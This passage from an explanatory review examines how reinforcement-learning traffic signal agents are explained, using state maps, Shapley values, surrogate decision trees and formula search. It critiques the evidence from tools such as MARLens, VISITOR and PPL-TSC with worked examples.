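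Agent A1's phase band changed in the same way. It flickered throughout the first episode, but in the last it had four distinct parts matching the four traffic stages. A1's critic score stayed within a narrow range in the first episode, whatever the traffic, but in the last it rose when traffic flowed well and fell when it did not. In the final stage, when north–south is the main direction, the trained agent kept north–south green until a queue built up on the west–east road. The untrained agent sometimes caused severe congestion in that stage.

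The professor then opened the state map in the Episode Detail, where each point is one agent's situation at one moment. For A1 in the last stage, the points formed two clusters. The smaller one contained moments when A1 gave west–east traffic a green light, and more vehicles tended to be waiting there. The larger one contained moments when A1 gave north–south traffic a green light, and rewards were low in its upper part, where the main road was congested.

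Most of this evidence for learning comes from the bands and sectors, and it is good. The agents went from treating both directions alike to following the demand. The actors receive only queue lengths at their own intersections, with no clock, so they cannot simply have memorised when each stage begins. An actor may still change during a training episode as its network is updated, but another expert found the same match between traffic and signals in the test episode, after training.

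The comparison is much weaker evidence of how good the final policy is, because an untrained network is easy to outperform and both episodes had identical demand. Comparing the last episode with one controlled by MaxPressure, the queue-based rule, would have been a harder test.

### Groups that the inputs create

The two clusters in A1's state map are weaker evidence than they appear. Zhang and colleagues give t-SNE four types of input for this map: the traffic at the intersection, the agent's action, its reward and the time step. The squared distance between two states is then a sum:

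traffic difference² + action difference² + reward difference² + time difference²

If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two moments with different actions differ by 1 on the action input, the largest possible difference. Five extra vehicles on an approach that holds at most twenty make a difference of 0.25, or 0.0625 after squaring. Choosing a different phase therefore adds sixteen times as much to the squared distance between two moments as five extra vehicles do. t-SNE would almost certainly separate the points by action, even if the agent had chosen its actions at random.

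Without rescaling, time would dominate instead, because two moments 400 seconds apart would contribute 160,000 to the sum, while a change of action would contribute 1. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they scaled the inputs.

The same caution applies to reward. Reward was one of the inputs used to position the points, so the grouping of low-reward states in the upper part of a cluster is less informative than it seems. Because reward is computed from the queue and the phase change, both are counted twice in the distance between points.

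In the test episode, another expert found four groups in agent A0's state map and noticed that states within a group had similar times and traffic. Roughly four groups are to be expected, because time was an input and the demand has four stages. In episode 17, the states of A1 and B1 formed long chains. Their phase never changed and their queues grew steadily, so each state was most similar to the ones just before and after it. A chain like this shows gradual change, whether good or bad, but the pale colour of the points, which marks low rewards, pointed to a fault.

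A1 gave west–east a green light when more vehicles were waiting there. The inputs do not guarantee this link between action and traffic, and an agent choosing phases at random would not have shown it. But an analyst could find the same link in the log, without a map, by comparing average queues before each choice of phase.

The traffic map avoids most of these problems because its only inputs are vehicle counts, with time shown by colour. However, its four clusters match four stages that the researchers programmed. West–east roads fill in the first stage and north–south roads in the second under almost any controller, so the clusters show that the map can recover a known pattern but reveal little about what the agents learned. Time can also affect the layout indirectly, because the map has a point for every second and traffic changes little from one second to the next. With a perplexity of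 30, many points may have most of their neighbours in the seconds immediately before and after them.

Researchers could run a simple test on each map. They could redraw the state map from traffic alone and colour the points by action. If the colours still separated, the agent's choices would follow the traffic closely. They could also draw the traffic map for a fixed-time plan. If the same four clusters appeared, the agents would not be their cause. *Factoring out prior knowledge from low-dimensional embeddings* (2021) offers a more elaborate option, modifying t-SNE's objective so that the map leaves out structure the user already knows. With the demand stages factored out, any remaining groups would be more interesting.

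### VISITOR: paths through many episodes

Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) emphasise the order of events more in *VISITOR*. Their system maps the states an agent passes through and joins consecutive states with lines, so each episode becomes a path. It uses UMAP, another nonlinear projection method, which they found generally balanced local detail and overall layout better than t-SNE or PCA.

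All episodes, agents and training checkpoints share one projection, so a user can compare positions across them, for example to see whether a trained agent reaches states that an untrained one never did. If the first and last episodes were projected separately, positions on one map would have no relation to positions on the other.

VISITOR highlights decision points, where similar states lead to different paths. It first merges states that are very close together, then bundles the paths between them and colours the places where paths split or join. For traffic signals, a decision point might be two equal queues where one version of an agent picks west–east and another picks north–south. Other views map the transitions between states, or connect each state to the activity inside the agent's neural network. Two situations that look different on screen may produce almost the same activity, which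 suggests that the agent has not learned to distinguish them.

Metz and colleagues tested the system with eight experts on three Atari video games. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for oxygen, the untrained agent's states formed a separate cluster because the submarine stayed near the bottom of the screen. A state's height on the map roughly matched the submarine's height in the game. Four of five experts worked out that the trained agent had learned to refill its oxygen, and two of them first noticed this on the map. Only two of the five discovered that the agent also had to collect divers to refill.

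The maps were the hardest part to use. In the first round of the study, experts relied on the reward curve and pictures of individual states, and often neglected the map until someone explained it. Metz and colleagues added the decision point view in response, and the experts in the second round liked that it was simpler.

VISITOR also builds some structure into its maps. The projection uses actions as additional information, and the algorithm that suggests clusters takes time into account, so consecutive states are more likely to be grouped together. Every such map, including those in MARLens, is also limited to states that agents have visited. After training on the MARLens demand pattern, the map has no region for a closed road or a sudden crowd leaving a stadium, and it does not indicate that these situations are missing.

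### MARLViz: one point for each agent

Replaying every episode is slow. Fifty MARLens training episodes contain about 22 hours of simulated traffic, and a viewer has to follow four intersections at once. Lee and colleagues built MARLViz, their snake-game system, to address this difficulty. They argue that when several agents move together, it is hard to tell what each is doing and how it affects the others, and that comparing agents trained under different settings takes even longer.

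In MARLViz, each point on the map represents an agent's behaviour over a whole game. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each agent's actions into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct them. The system then reduces these lists to two dimensions, so that agents with similar behaviour should be close together. When the user selects a cluster, other views show its members' game modes, numbers of agents and reward settings. The user can then open a single game to see where each agent moved and when it earned rewards.

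Lee and colleagues mapped 216 agents from 72 scenarios. Most agents in a cluster they selected came from particular settings, and they concluded that settings and behaviour are strongly correlated. They also describe two styles of play. Some agents mostly went straight, covered more of the board and ate more fruit, while others turned more, stayed in a smaller area and earned more of their reward from the passing of time.

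The match between clusters and settings in Lee and colleagues' map is more informative than the match between clusters and actions in MARLens, because the settings are not inputs to the map. However, Lee and colleagues give no measure of the correlation, and different game rules may force different movements whatever the agents learn. A stronger test would train several agents with the same settings and check whether the map places them closer to one another than to agents trained with other settings.

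In signal control, a map of this type would be pointless for the four final agents of one training run. But 50 episodes with four agents each give 200 records of behaviour, almost as many as Lee and colleagues had. The map might have placed A1 and B1 in episode 17 next to each other and away from the other records, but a user could not rely on this because t-SNE has difficulty with outliers.

### Counting named behaviours

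A user can also follow training without any projection. In *Visualizing the Evolution of Multi-agent Game-playing Behaviors*, Agarwal, Latif and colleagues (2022) trained a team of agents to play Pommerman, a game in which players place bombs. At regular intervals during training, they had the team play against a strong opponent. They defined thirteen behaviours specific to the game and counted how often each occurred in 600 matches. The counts show when and in what order the team acquired behaviours.

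Each of these counts has a plain meaning, unlike a position on a t-SNE map. Signal researchers could similarly count phase switches, or record the longest red light while vehicles were waiting. In episode 17, north–south traffic at A1 and B1 had a red light for the entire 1,600 seconds, so ranking episodes by their longest red light would have put this one at the top. However, someone has to think of a behaviour before it can be measured. The expert who found episode 17 said that researchers previously had to write their own programs to catch such cases.

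## Measuring which roads and neighbours influence a decision

When agent A0 gives west–east traffic a green light, the log records its choice and the queues at that moment. A user may also want to know which queue most influenced the decision and whether the neighbouring intersections affected it. MARLens measures these influences with Shapley values, which divide a neural network's output among its inputs.

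### How the Shapley value shares out credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players achieves together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote, but none can alone. Each party's Shapley value is therefore one third, so the small party has as much voting power as the large ones.

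For a neural network, the players are the inputs and the achievement is the output. An analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output changes as each becomes known, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For input i out of n inputs, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

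Suppose an actor observes only two queues. It chooses west–east green with probability 0.5 when neither queue is known, 0.8 when only the west–east queue is known, 0.4 when only the north–south queue is known, and 0.6 when both are known.

| Order | Change from west–east queue | Change from north–south queue |
|---|---|---|
| West–east first | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| North–south first | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
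| Average | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The west–east queue raised the probability of a west–east green and the north–south queue lowered it. The two credits add up to +0.10, the difference between 0.6 and the starting value of 0.5.

Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total change, inputs with identical effects must get equal credit, and an input that never changes the output must get none. If an analyst adds two outputs together, each input's credit for the sum must also equal the sum of its credits for the two outputs. These conditions determine how to divide the credit once v(S) is known for every group, but not how to find v(S).

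### What SHAP substitutes for an unknown queue

A trained actor needs a number for every input, so it can't compute an output when the north–south queue is unknown. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, substitutes recorded values for the unknown input. To find the 0.8 in the example, it would keep the current west–east queue, insert north–south queues from other recorded moments, and average the actor's outputs. If three such queues gave 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, the average would be 0.8.

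With many inputs, there are too many groups to try them all. A common version, Kernel SHAP, tries a sample of groups and fits the outputs with a simple formula that adds one credit for each known input to the starting value. It gives most weight to groups in which nearly all inputs are known or nearly all are unknown. With the right weights, the fitted credits estimate the Shapley values.

The credits depend on which recorded moments the analyst takes substitute inputs from. Suppose an actor gives west–east green a probability of 0.95 throughout the first traffic stage, but 0.5 on average over the episode. For a decision in the first stage, the credits sum to +0.45 if the substitutes come from the whole episode, but to zero if they come only from that stage, although the actor and its decision are the same.

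Beechey and colleagues show that the credits also depend on how an agent is assumed to act when information is missing. In their example, a driverless car reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance to its destination, and it turns right. One version of the car follows the arrow and turns at random if the arrow is hidden. A second version can also work out the correct turn from the distance. Both versions turn right every time when the whole sign is visible, so watching them in that situation cannot tell them apart. But the arrow gets all the credit (+0.5) in the first version, while the arrow and the distance get +0.25 each in the second.

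### Queues that rise and fall together

One method fills in each unknown queue independently of the known ones. The other uses only recorded moments that match the known inputs. The two can give different answers when queues are correlated, as they usually are in traffic, because the first ignores those correlations.

Suppose the queues on A0's two west–east approaches are both long half of the time and both short the other half. The actor uses only the queue on B0A0, and gives west–east green a probability of 0.9 when that queue is long and 0.3 when it is short. Both queues are now long, so the probability is 0.9, compared with an average of 0.6.

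B0A0 gets +0.3 under SHAP's usual method, and the other approach gets 0. With matching moments, either queue reveals that B0A0 is long, so each gets +0.15. The first result is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a broken detector on the other approach would change the signal, which it would not. The second is useful to someone predicting the signal from whichever queue is visible.

Beechey and colleagues prefer matching moments because the usual method can create impossible situations. In the MARLens test network, the usual method could combine a long west–east queue from the first stage with a long north–south queue from the second. If these queues never occurred together in training, the actor's output for the combination may be arbitrary, but the method still includes it in the average.

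This problem is worse for a critic because its inputs include the actors' phase probabilities. If it receives both of A1's probabilities, which must add up to 1, SHAP can combine a west–east probability of 0.9 from one moment with a north–south probability of 0.8 from another. Using only matching moments would avoid this, but would spread credit among inputs that carry the same information. In a test episode, A1's queues fully determine its phase probabilities, so those probabilities could get credit even if they had no effect on the critic's output. Saulières describes Causal SHAP, a variant that accounts for dependencies between inputs.

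### Explaining an action, an estimate or an outcome

An analyst must also choose which output to divide. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcome it achieves, and predictions of that outcome. The second version of the driverless car example shows how much these can differ. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so it can expect a total of 8 points when starting from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes.

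| What the analyst explains at the first junction | Credit for the arrow |
|---|---|
| The probability of turning right | +0.25 |
| The estimate of future points | −0.25 |
| The points the car goes on to collect | 0 |

The arrow helps the car choose a turn. It also shows that the car is at the first junction, which lowers the estimate from its average of 8.5 to 8. But the arrow does not affect how many points the car collects, because the car would collect the same number after either turn.

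For a signal agent, dividing the actor's phase probability among its inputs explains the action, and dividing the critic's score explains a prediction. Explaining the outcome requires running a simulation with a queue hidden from the actor at one moment, then measuring the traffic. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning had not explained outcomes.

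### The first uses on traffic signals

In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) trained an agent on a roundabout with 11 phases, using real traffic data. The roundabout had signals both at its entries and on the circulating road, so the right phase was harder to guess than at a simple crossing. They first compared the agent's preferred phases with the traffic, then used SHAP to estimate how the road detectors affected its choices. They concluded that these choices could be meaningfully explained in terms of traffic volumes and lane occupancy.

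Rizzo and colleagues divided the probabilities of the phases among the inputs, so their credits explain the agent's actions. But Beechey and colleagues point out that Rizzo's team did not specify which distribution of traffic situations they used for unknown inputs. Readers therefore cannot tell what "normal" traffic the credits are measured against.

*Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) used SHAP to show how each input affected each action in a deep Q-learning controller. In deep Q-learning, a network scores every possible action and the agent normally takes the highest-scoring one. The controller improved travel time by 21% and waiting time by 28% compared with fixed-time signals, but these figures don't measure whether the explanations were accurate.

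Beechey and colleagues class this work as explaining predictions and warn against reading it as an account of behaviour. The warning is right, even though a Q-learning agent's scores do decide its actions, because the choice depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose west–east green scores −40 and north–south green scores −45, and one long queue has a credit of −20 in both. That queue could have the largest credit for each action without affecting which one the agent chooses. Its contribution to the gap is its credit for one action minus its credit for the other, which here is zero.

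SHAP is still the most commonly used explanation method that works with any model, according to Saulières. Gozlan and Goldman used it in 2026 mainly as a comparison for their own forecasting method. SHAP identified the inputs behind a signal agent's choice at a single step, but could not reveal a lane blockage beyond the sensors' range.

### The bars and chords in MARLens

MARLens draws a ring with a coloured arc for each agent. Bars outside each arc represent the inputs, arranged clockwise in order of their Shapley values. The colour of a bar shows which agent the input belongs to, and pointing at the bar shows a name, such as a road name.

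Chords connect the arcs. A chord from A1 to A0 means that some of A1's features affect A0's decision. Its width shows the number of those features, not the strength of their influence. For example, if six of A1's features have a credit of 0.01 each and one of B0's has a credit of 0.30, A1's chord is six times as wide as B0's, although B0's feature has five times as much credit as A1's six together.

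The count also needs a cut-off, because neural networks tend to respond at least slightly to every input. If any non-zero credit counted, all the chords into A0 would be equally wide. Zhang and colleagues do not report the cut-off, and a different one could change which neighbour appears most influential.

They also do not say which network the bars and chords describe, only that they use SHAP to analyse "the neural networks of each agent". Only the critics receive other agents' observations and phase probabilities, so most of the chords must describe the critics. A chord for a road such as A1A0 could be an exception. The road starts at A1, but its queue is part of A0's own observation, so if the program assigned the road to A1, the chord could describe an input to A0's actor.

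Episode 17 also suggests that the Shapley values describe the critics' estimates. An expert used the values to identify the queue on A2A1, the north–south road into A1, as the most important feature. But A1 kept the west–east light green throughout, however long that queue grew, so the queue had no visible effect on the agent's choice. It would have had a large effect on the critic's estimate of future penalties. The expert similarly explained that this feature became the most important because long congestion had reduced the reward so much.

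It can also be unclear whether a bar describes one moment or summarises a whole episode. In a summary, positive and negative credits can cancel out. Beechey and colleagues proved that, with matching moments, every input's credit for an action averages zero over the agent's own experience. Averaging the absolute values of the credits would avoid this, but then a user could not tell whether a queue favoured west–east or north–south traffic.

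### Do the agents cooperate?

The expert who examined the test episode noticed that many of the highest bars had the colours of other agents, and took this to mean that those agents strongly influenced each action. "Agents tend to observe each other's actions, reflecting the process of cooperation among agents," the expert said.

The colours are weak evidence for this because 18 of the 24 inputs to A0's critic belong to other agents. If the Shapley values were assigned at random, the highest bar would still have another agent's colour three times out of four.

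The actors do not observe each other's actions, and A1 can affect A0's choice at run time only through traffic. In a Shapley analysis, the best measure of this influence would be the credit for A0's choice assigned to the queue on A1A0, the road from A1 to A0. That credit would not separate the effect of A1's signals on the queue from the effect of traffic volume.

Even if A1's actions strongly affect the critic's score, the agents may not be cooperating, because the vehicles A1 releases soon join A0's queues whether or not either agent considers the other.

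A neighbour can, however, influence what an agent learns. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic scores higher, so a neighbour's input matters when it changes which of the agent's own actions scores higher. The invented scores below show two possible critics for A0.

| | A0 gives west–east green | A0 gives north–south green | Advantage of west–east |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic, A1 on west–east | −40 | −45 | +5 |
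| First critic, A1 on north–south | −60 | −65 | +5 |
| Second critic, A1 on west–east | −40 | −45 | +5 |
| Second critic, A1 on north–south | −48 | −43 | −5 |

In the first critic, A1's phase changes the score by 20 points, so it would get a large Shapley value. But west–east is better for A0 by 5 points whichever phase A1 chooses, so A1's phase doesn't change the direction in which training moves A0's actor. In the second critic, A1's phase changes the score by at most 8 points, but it changes which phase is better for A0. The neighbour with the larger Shapley value can therefore have less influence on training.

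Even with the second critic, A0's actor cannot learn to respond to A1's phase, because it never observes that phase. It can only learn what works best on average for its own queues. If A1 was on west–east in three quarters of the training moments when A0 observed a given set of queues, the average advantage of west–east was 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points. Training would move A0 towards west–east for those queues, even when A1 was on north–south.

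In the expert's most detailed example, at second 1,000, A0 had similar numbers of vehicles in both directions and chose west–east. The chord from A1 was wider than the others, and a decision tree imitating A0's critic relied mainly on features of A1, including A1's probability of west–east green. The expert concluded that A0 had chosen west–east because a north–south green might have interrupted A1's west–east traffic and caused congestion there.

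A1's phase cannot have been the immediate cause of the choice, although this reasoning about traffic is sensible and may describe how training shaped A0's policy.

People can easily build a plausible story from a set of credits. Beechey and colleagues report that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the credits of two inputs and interpreted them anyway. They advise treating such stories as hypotheses to be tested.

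To test the expert's account of training, researchers could retrain A0 with a critic that receives nothing from A1, then compare the old and new actors on the same queues. They would need to repeat both kinds of training from several random starts, because training runs can produce different actors even with the same critic design. If only the actors trained with A1's information favoured west–east when the queues were equal, that would support the expert's account. To show cooperation, researchers would also have to find that A0 accepted longer queues at its own intersection and that traffic across the network improved as a result.

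### The cost of exact values

Each additional input doubles the number of groups, so an actor with four queues has only 16. If an analyst fills in unknown queues from the 160 decisions of one episode, calculating exact credits for one choice takes at most 16 × 160 = 2,560 runs of a small network. MARLens could therefore show exact credits for the actors, separately from those for the critics.

A critic with 24 inputs has about 16.8 million groups of inputs, so the same method would take about 2.7 billion runs to explain one score. For sixteen intersections, the critic would have 96 inputs and about 8 × 10²⁸ groups. The analyst can use sampling to get estimates, but has to repeat it for every moment and again whenever training changes the network.

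Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, use neural networks to estimate the credits instead. To explain actions, they train one network to predict the agent's action probabilities when some inputs are hidden, and a second to estimate the credits for all inputs at once. A final correction makes the credits add up to the right total. After training, explaining a new situation takes a single run of the second network.

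They tested the method on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a small version with 8 inputs and 53 possible situations, they could calculate exact values for comparison, and the mean squared error of the estimates fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, which would be serious for the north–south queue in the two-queue example, whose credit was −0.15. Users would therefore need to know how far below 0.01 the error was.

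Larger versions had 24 to 36 inputs, and the biggest had at least 280 billion possible situations. Training took about as long for the biggest as for the smallest, and the second network needed 700,000 to 800,000 updates. This is encouraging for a critic with 24 inputs, but nobody could calculate exact values to check the results. The second network's low training error shows only that it matched the first network's approximations.

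Beechey and Şimşek also replaced the first network with a single randomly drawn situation that matched the known inputs. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values for the hidden inputs.

Explanations of an agent during training have to keep up with its changing policy. In a test on predictions, Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks alongside the agent. With one or two updates for each change to the policy, errors rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but they stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. The method has not yet been tested in formal user studies, and Beechey and Şimşek identify continuous observations as a difficulty. Queue lengths are whole numbers, but a controller that also observed vehicle speeds, which are continuous, would face this problem.

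An analyst who only wants to compare neighbours could reduce the computation by treating all six inputs from each agent as a single player. The critic in the MARLens test would then have four players and 16 groups, and exact values would again take 2,560 runs. Each neighbour would have one credit, which a chord's width could represent directly. Taking all of an agent's inputs from the same recorded moment would also keep its two phase probabilities consistent. The result would still describe the critic's score, not the actor's choice.

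### Responsibility for congestion and attention weights

In *Shapley value-based congestion attribution*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use intersections as players, but divide the whole road network's congestion among them. They jointly train only the agents most responsible for the congestion, or let agents decide one after another in an order based on responsibility. In their experiments, this made training more efficient and improved traffic compared with other methods.

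These shares measure something different from the chords in MARLens, because an intersection may cause much of the congestion even if no other agent's network responds strongly to its inputs. The calculation also needs a default for any intersection "missing" from a group. Replacing its agent with a fixed-time plan could give different shares from replacing it with a random controller.

Another method is to build a measure of influence into the controller. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that processes each lane and phase separately and connects them through attention, which calculates how much weight to give each piece of information. The resulting table of weights links signal phases to the volumes and queues on particular approach roads. In simulation, the controller produced less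 delay than the methods they compared it with, and they report that the weights agreed with established principles of traffic engineering.

Attention weights come from the controller's own calculation, so using them doesn't require invented values for missing queues. But a large weight does not prove that a queue changed the decision, because later parts of the network may barely use that information. Agreement with engineering principles is also limited evidence, since the table could look sensible even if the decision depended on something else. Changing only the queue on a heavily weighted lane would be a more direct check.

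## Decision trees and short rules that imitate the network

A decision tree shows the queue lengths at which an agent's choice changes, whereas a Shapley value gives only a queue's share of the credit for one choice. The tree tests conditions, such as whether more than five vehicles are waiting on B0A0, and each branch ends in a phase. A tree trained to imitate a neural network is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the original. Saulières lists 34 works that explain a policy with a surrogate, and 17 of them use decision trees.

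### How a tree learns to imitate a network

To train a surrogate tree, an analyst records each observation the network received and the action it chose in response. The tree learns only from these pairs, so it copies the network's mistakes along with its good choices.

1. Put all the pairs in one group. Suppose there are 160 from one episode, and the network chose west–east green in 80 of them and north–south green in the other 80.
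2. Try every input and every threshold, and measure how mixed the choices are in the two groups that each test creates. A standard measure is the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of the two phases in a group. It is 0 if all the choices are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly divided.
3. Keep the test with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size. Suppose this is "more than 5 vehicles waiting on B0A0". Above the threshold, the network chose west–east in 65 of 70 cases. Otherwise, it chose north–south in 75 of 90. The impurities are 0.13 and 0.28, and their weighted average is 0.21, down from 0.5.
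4. Divide each group again in the same way, until the tree reaches a size limit or every group contains only one choice.
5. Label each final group, called a leaf, with its most common choice.

A user reads the tree from the top. For example, one path might lead to west–east green when there are more than 5 vehicles on B0A0 and at most 7 on A1A0. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020), which describes how to extract trees from trained networks, explains that every situation follows exactly one path. The paper also uses forests, in which many trees vote on the action. A forest can imitate a network more closely, but it has no single path to read.

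The critic outputs a score, so imitating it requires a regression tree. The algorithm picks tests that reduce the spread of scores within each group, and each leaf gives an average score.

Short trees are easy to read, but they copy some simple rules badly. Suppose a network gives green to the longer of two queues, or to west–east if they are equal, and each queue has 0 to 9 vehicles. Each test in an ordinary tree involves only one queue. A tree with one test matches the network for at most 75 of the 100 possible combinations, a tree with four leaves can match 88, and a perfect copy needs 19 leaves. If the analyst also supplies the difference between the queues as an input, one test is enough. A tree with many thresholds may therefore express a rule that an engineer could state in one sentence.

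### The actor and critic trees in MARLens

Zhang and colleagues train separate trees for each agent's actor and critic, and only the actor's tree can describe how the agent chooses a phase.

The Policy Explainer draws one large tree with a branch for each agent, in that agent's colour. Each branch splits into the critic's tree on the left, which leads to a score, and the actor's tree on the right, which leads to a pie chart of phase probabilities. Each test appears as a range of values, with a red bar marking the current value. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from PolicyExplainer, an earlier tool for single agents, but replaced its text labels with these small charts. They describe the thickness of a path once as the range of values and once as the number of rules, so users may be unsure how to read it.

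An expert used the trees to study agent A0 in the test episode. The expert saved a snapshot of the trees at seconds 200, 600, 1,000 and 1,400, the midpoints of the four traffic stages, because traffic is steady then. The main features in all four snapshots were the numbers of vehicles on A1A0 and B0A0, the north–south and west–east roads from the neighbouring intersections. At second 200, B0A0 had far more vehicles than A1A0, and A0 chose west–east green. At second 1,000, the numbers were similar, and A0 again chose west–east green.

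The expert concluded that A0 favours the busier road and compared this to priority control, in which the main road stays green until too many vehicles are waiting on the side road.

This is a reasonable guess, but four moments are too few to establish it. The invented numbers below fit two different rules. One gives green to the longer queue, and to west–east in a tie. The other gives north–south green whenever more than 4 vehicles are waiting on A1A0, regardless of the queue on B0A0.

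| Moment | Vehicles on B0A0 | Vehicles on A1A0 | Longer queue first | North–south if A1A0 exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 200 | 8 | 0 | West–east | West–east |
| Second 600 | 0 | 8 | North–south | North–south |
| Second 1,000 | 3 | 3 | West–east | West–east |
| Second 1,400 | 2 | 9 | North–south | North–south |
| Both roads busy | 12 | 6 | West–east | North–south |

The rules differ only in the last row, which none of the four midpoints covers. To find the threshold, the expert could have compared the decisions just before and after each phase change in stages 3 and 4, when both roads have traffic.

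Another expert concluded that the agent at intersection B1 had neglected a few vehicles stuck on A1B1, a road into the intersection, because the path through the actor's tree depended only on C1B1, another road into B1, which was empty. The expert may be right, but a missing test is weak evidence that the network ignores a road. The tree algorithm leaves out any input that does little to separate the recorded choices, including one that matters only in rare situations. It may also leave out one of two queues that usually rise and fall together, because a test on either separates the choices about equally well. Adding vehicles to A1B1 in the actor's input and checking whether its phase probabilities changed would have tested the claim directly.

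### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate makes the same choice as the network:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ 1[tree(oₜ) = network(oₜ)]

Here N is the number of recorded decisions and oₜ is the observation at decision t. The term in the sum is 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they differ. A regression tree needs a different measure, such as its average error.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the fidelity of their actor trees or the error of their critic trees, so a MARLens user cannot tell how often a path leads to a phase the actor did not choose. Kravaris and colleagues do report fidelity for their air traffic trees.

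A tree with high fidelity can still make serious mistakes. In an episode with 160 decisions, 95% fidelity means 8 mismatches. These hardly matter if the actor gave both phases nearly equal probabilities. But all 8 may fall in rare, difficult situations, such as when a queue has begun to block the intersection behind it. Half of the decisions in the MARLens episode come from the first two stages, when only one direction has new traffic. If a tree with 95% fidelity overall matched the network throughout those stages, its fidelity in the other two would be only 90%.

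A useless surrogate can score just as well. If the network changed phase 8 times during the episode, a surrogate that always predicts the network's previous choice is right 152 times out of 160 but misses every change.

An analyst could report fidelity separately for each traffic stage and for the decisions that changed the phase. Testing the tree on episodes outside its training data would also help, because a tree with a leaf for every recorded observation can reach 100% fidelity by memorising them. MARLens already saves the actor's output, so it could also mark each moment when the tree and the actor disagree.

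### Earlier surrogates for traffic signals

Researchers had extracted decision trees from signal controllers before MARLens. In *Extracting Decision Tree from Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, recorded its observations and choices, and fitted trees to them with two standard algorithms, CART and ID3. They found that the trees clarified how the agent made decisions. A journal version followed in 2022.

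Chen and colleagues describe another study that used VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, to build trees for signal control. VIPER improves on simple copying in two ways. First, it runs the simulation with the tree in control and records what the network would have chosen in the resulting situations. The tree can then learn how to recover from its own mistakes, which may never appear in records of the network controlling the signals. Second, VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice would lose more points. If the network scores the two phases at −40 and −41, a mistake loses 1 point. If it scores them at −40 and −90, a mistake loses 50 points, and the situation gets 50 times the weight.

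*Learning an interpretable traffic signal control policy*, by Ault, Hanna and Sharon, instead presents control rules as polynomials, which are weighted sums of powers of the traffic measurements. It reports that such a rule can be as effective as a deep neural network. Chen and colleagues also describe "regulatable" surrogates, whose output only rises or only falls as a measurement increases. An engineer can then be sure, for example, that a longer queue never makes a green light less likely.

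### PPL-TSC: a formula that scores each phase

Xie and colleagues consider polynomials with a fixed structure too restrictive for complex control. Their method, PPL-TSC, searches for the structure of the formula as well as its numbers. The formula gives every available phase a score, and the phase with the highest score gets the green:

score of phase p = f(traffic for phase p) + βₚ

All intersections in a network share the function f, but each phase at each intersection has its own constant adjustment βₚ. The search has four steps.

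1. A large language model writes candidate functions as short programs, using the same kinds of traffic data as the network.
2. Automatic checks reject functions that could crash or that contradict basic traffic principles. For instance, extra vehicles waiting for a phase must not lower its score.
3. An optimiser sets the adjustments so that the formula matches as many of the network's recorded choices as possible.
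4. A simulation measures average travel time with the formula controlling the signals. The formula's rating is its fidelity plus a performance score, which is 1 if it does at least as well as the network and lower if it does worse.

The language model then revises the candidates, and the method keeps a revision only if its rating is higher. A search with five candidates and five rounds cost about 3.5 US cents in language model usage, and the finished formula runs without the language model.

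In one case, Xie and colleagues imitated a network called MPLight at a single intersection in Hangzhou. Leaving out the adjustment, the search produced this function:

f = total pressure + highest pressure + 0.15 × active

For each direction that the phase serves, pressure is the number of vehicles upstream minus the number downstream, rescaled. "Active" is 1 if the phase is already green and 0 otherwise, which discourages unnecessary switching. The formula made the same choice as the network 93% of the time, compared with 81% for MaxPressure, the well-known queue-based rule. Average travel time was 84 seconds with the formula, 86 with the network and 104 with MaxPressure. An engineer who knows MaxPressure could therefore start from that rule and study the cases where the network chooses differently.

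The adjustments for the four phases are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34, so the last phase starts 0.76 points behind the first two and needs higher pressure to get a green light. An engineer can see this disadvantage in the formula but not the reason for it, because the optimiser fitted the numbers to match the network's behaviour.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on seven road networks, ranging from single intersections in Hangzhou to a grid of 48 in Manhattan. Each had five traffic flows, giving 35 settings for each network they imitated. They imitated five types of neural controller, one of them in two versions:

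| Controller imitated | Average fidelity | Average travel time compared with the controller | Settings where travel time was no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 0.71 | 12% shorter | 17 of 35 |
| FRAP | 0.63 | 12% shorter | 24 of 35 |
| MPLight | 0.73 | 1% shorter | 21 of 35 |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 0.84 | 18% longer | 15 of 35 |
| EcoLight, any phase | 0.48 | 23% shorter | 30 of 35 |
| TinyLight | 0.64 | 8% longer | 21 of 35 |

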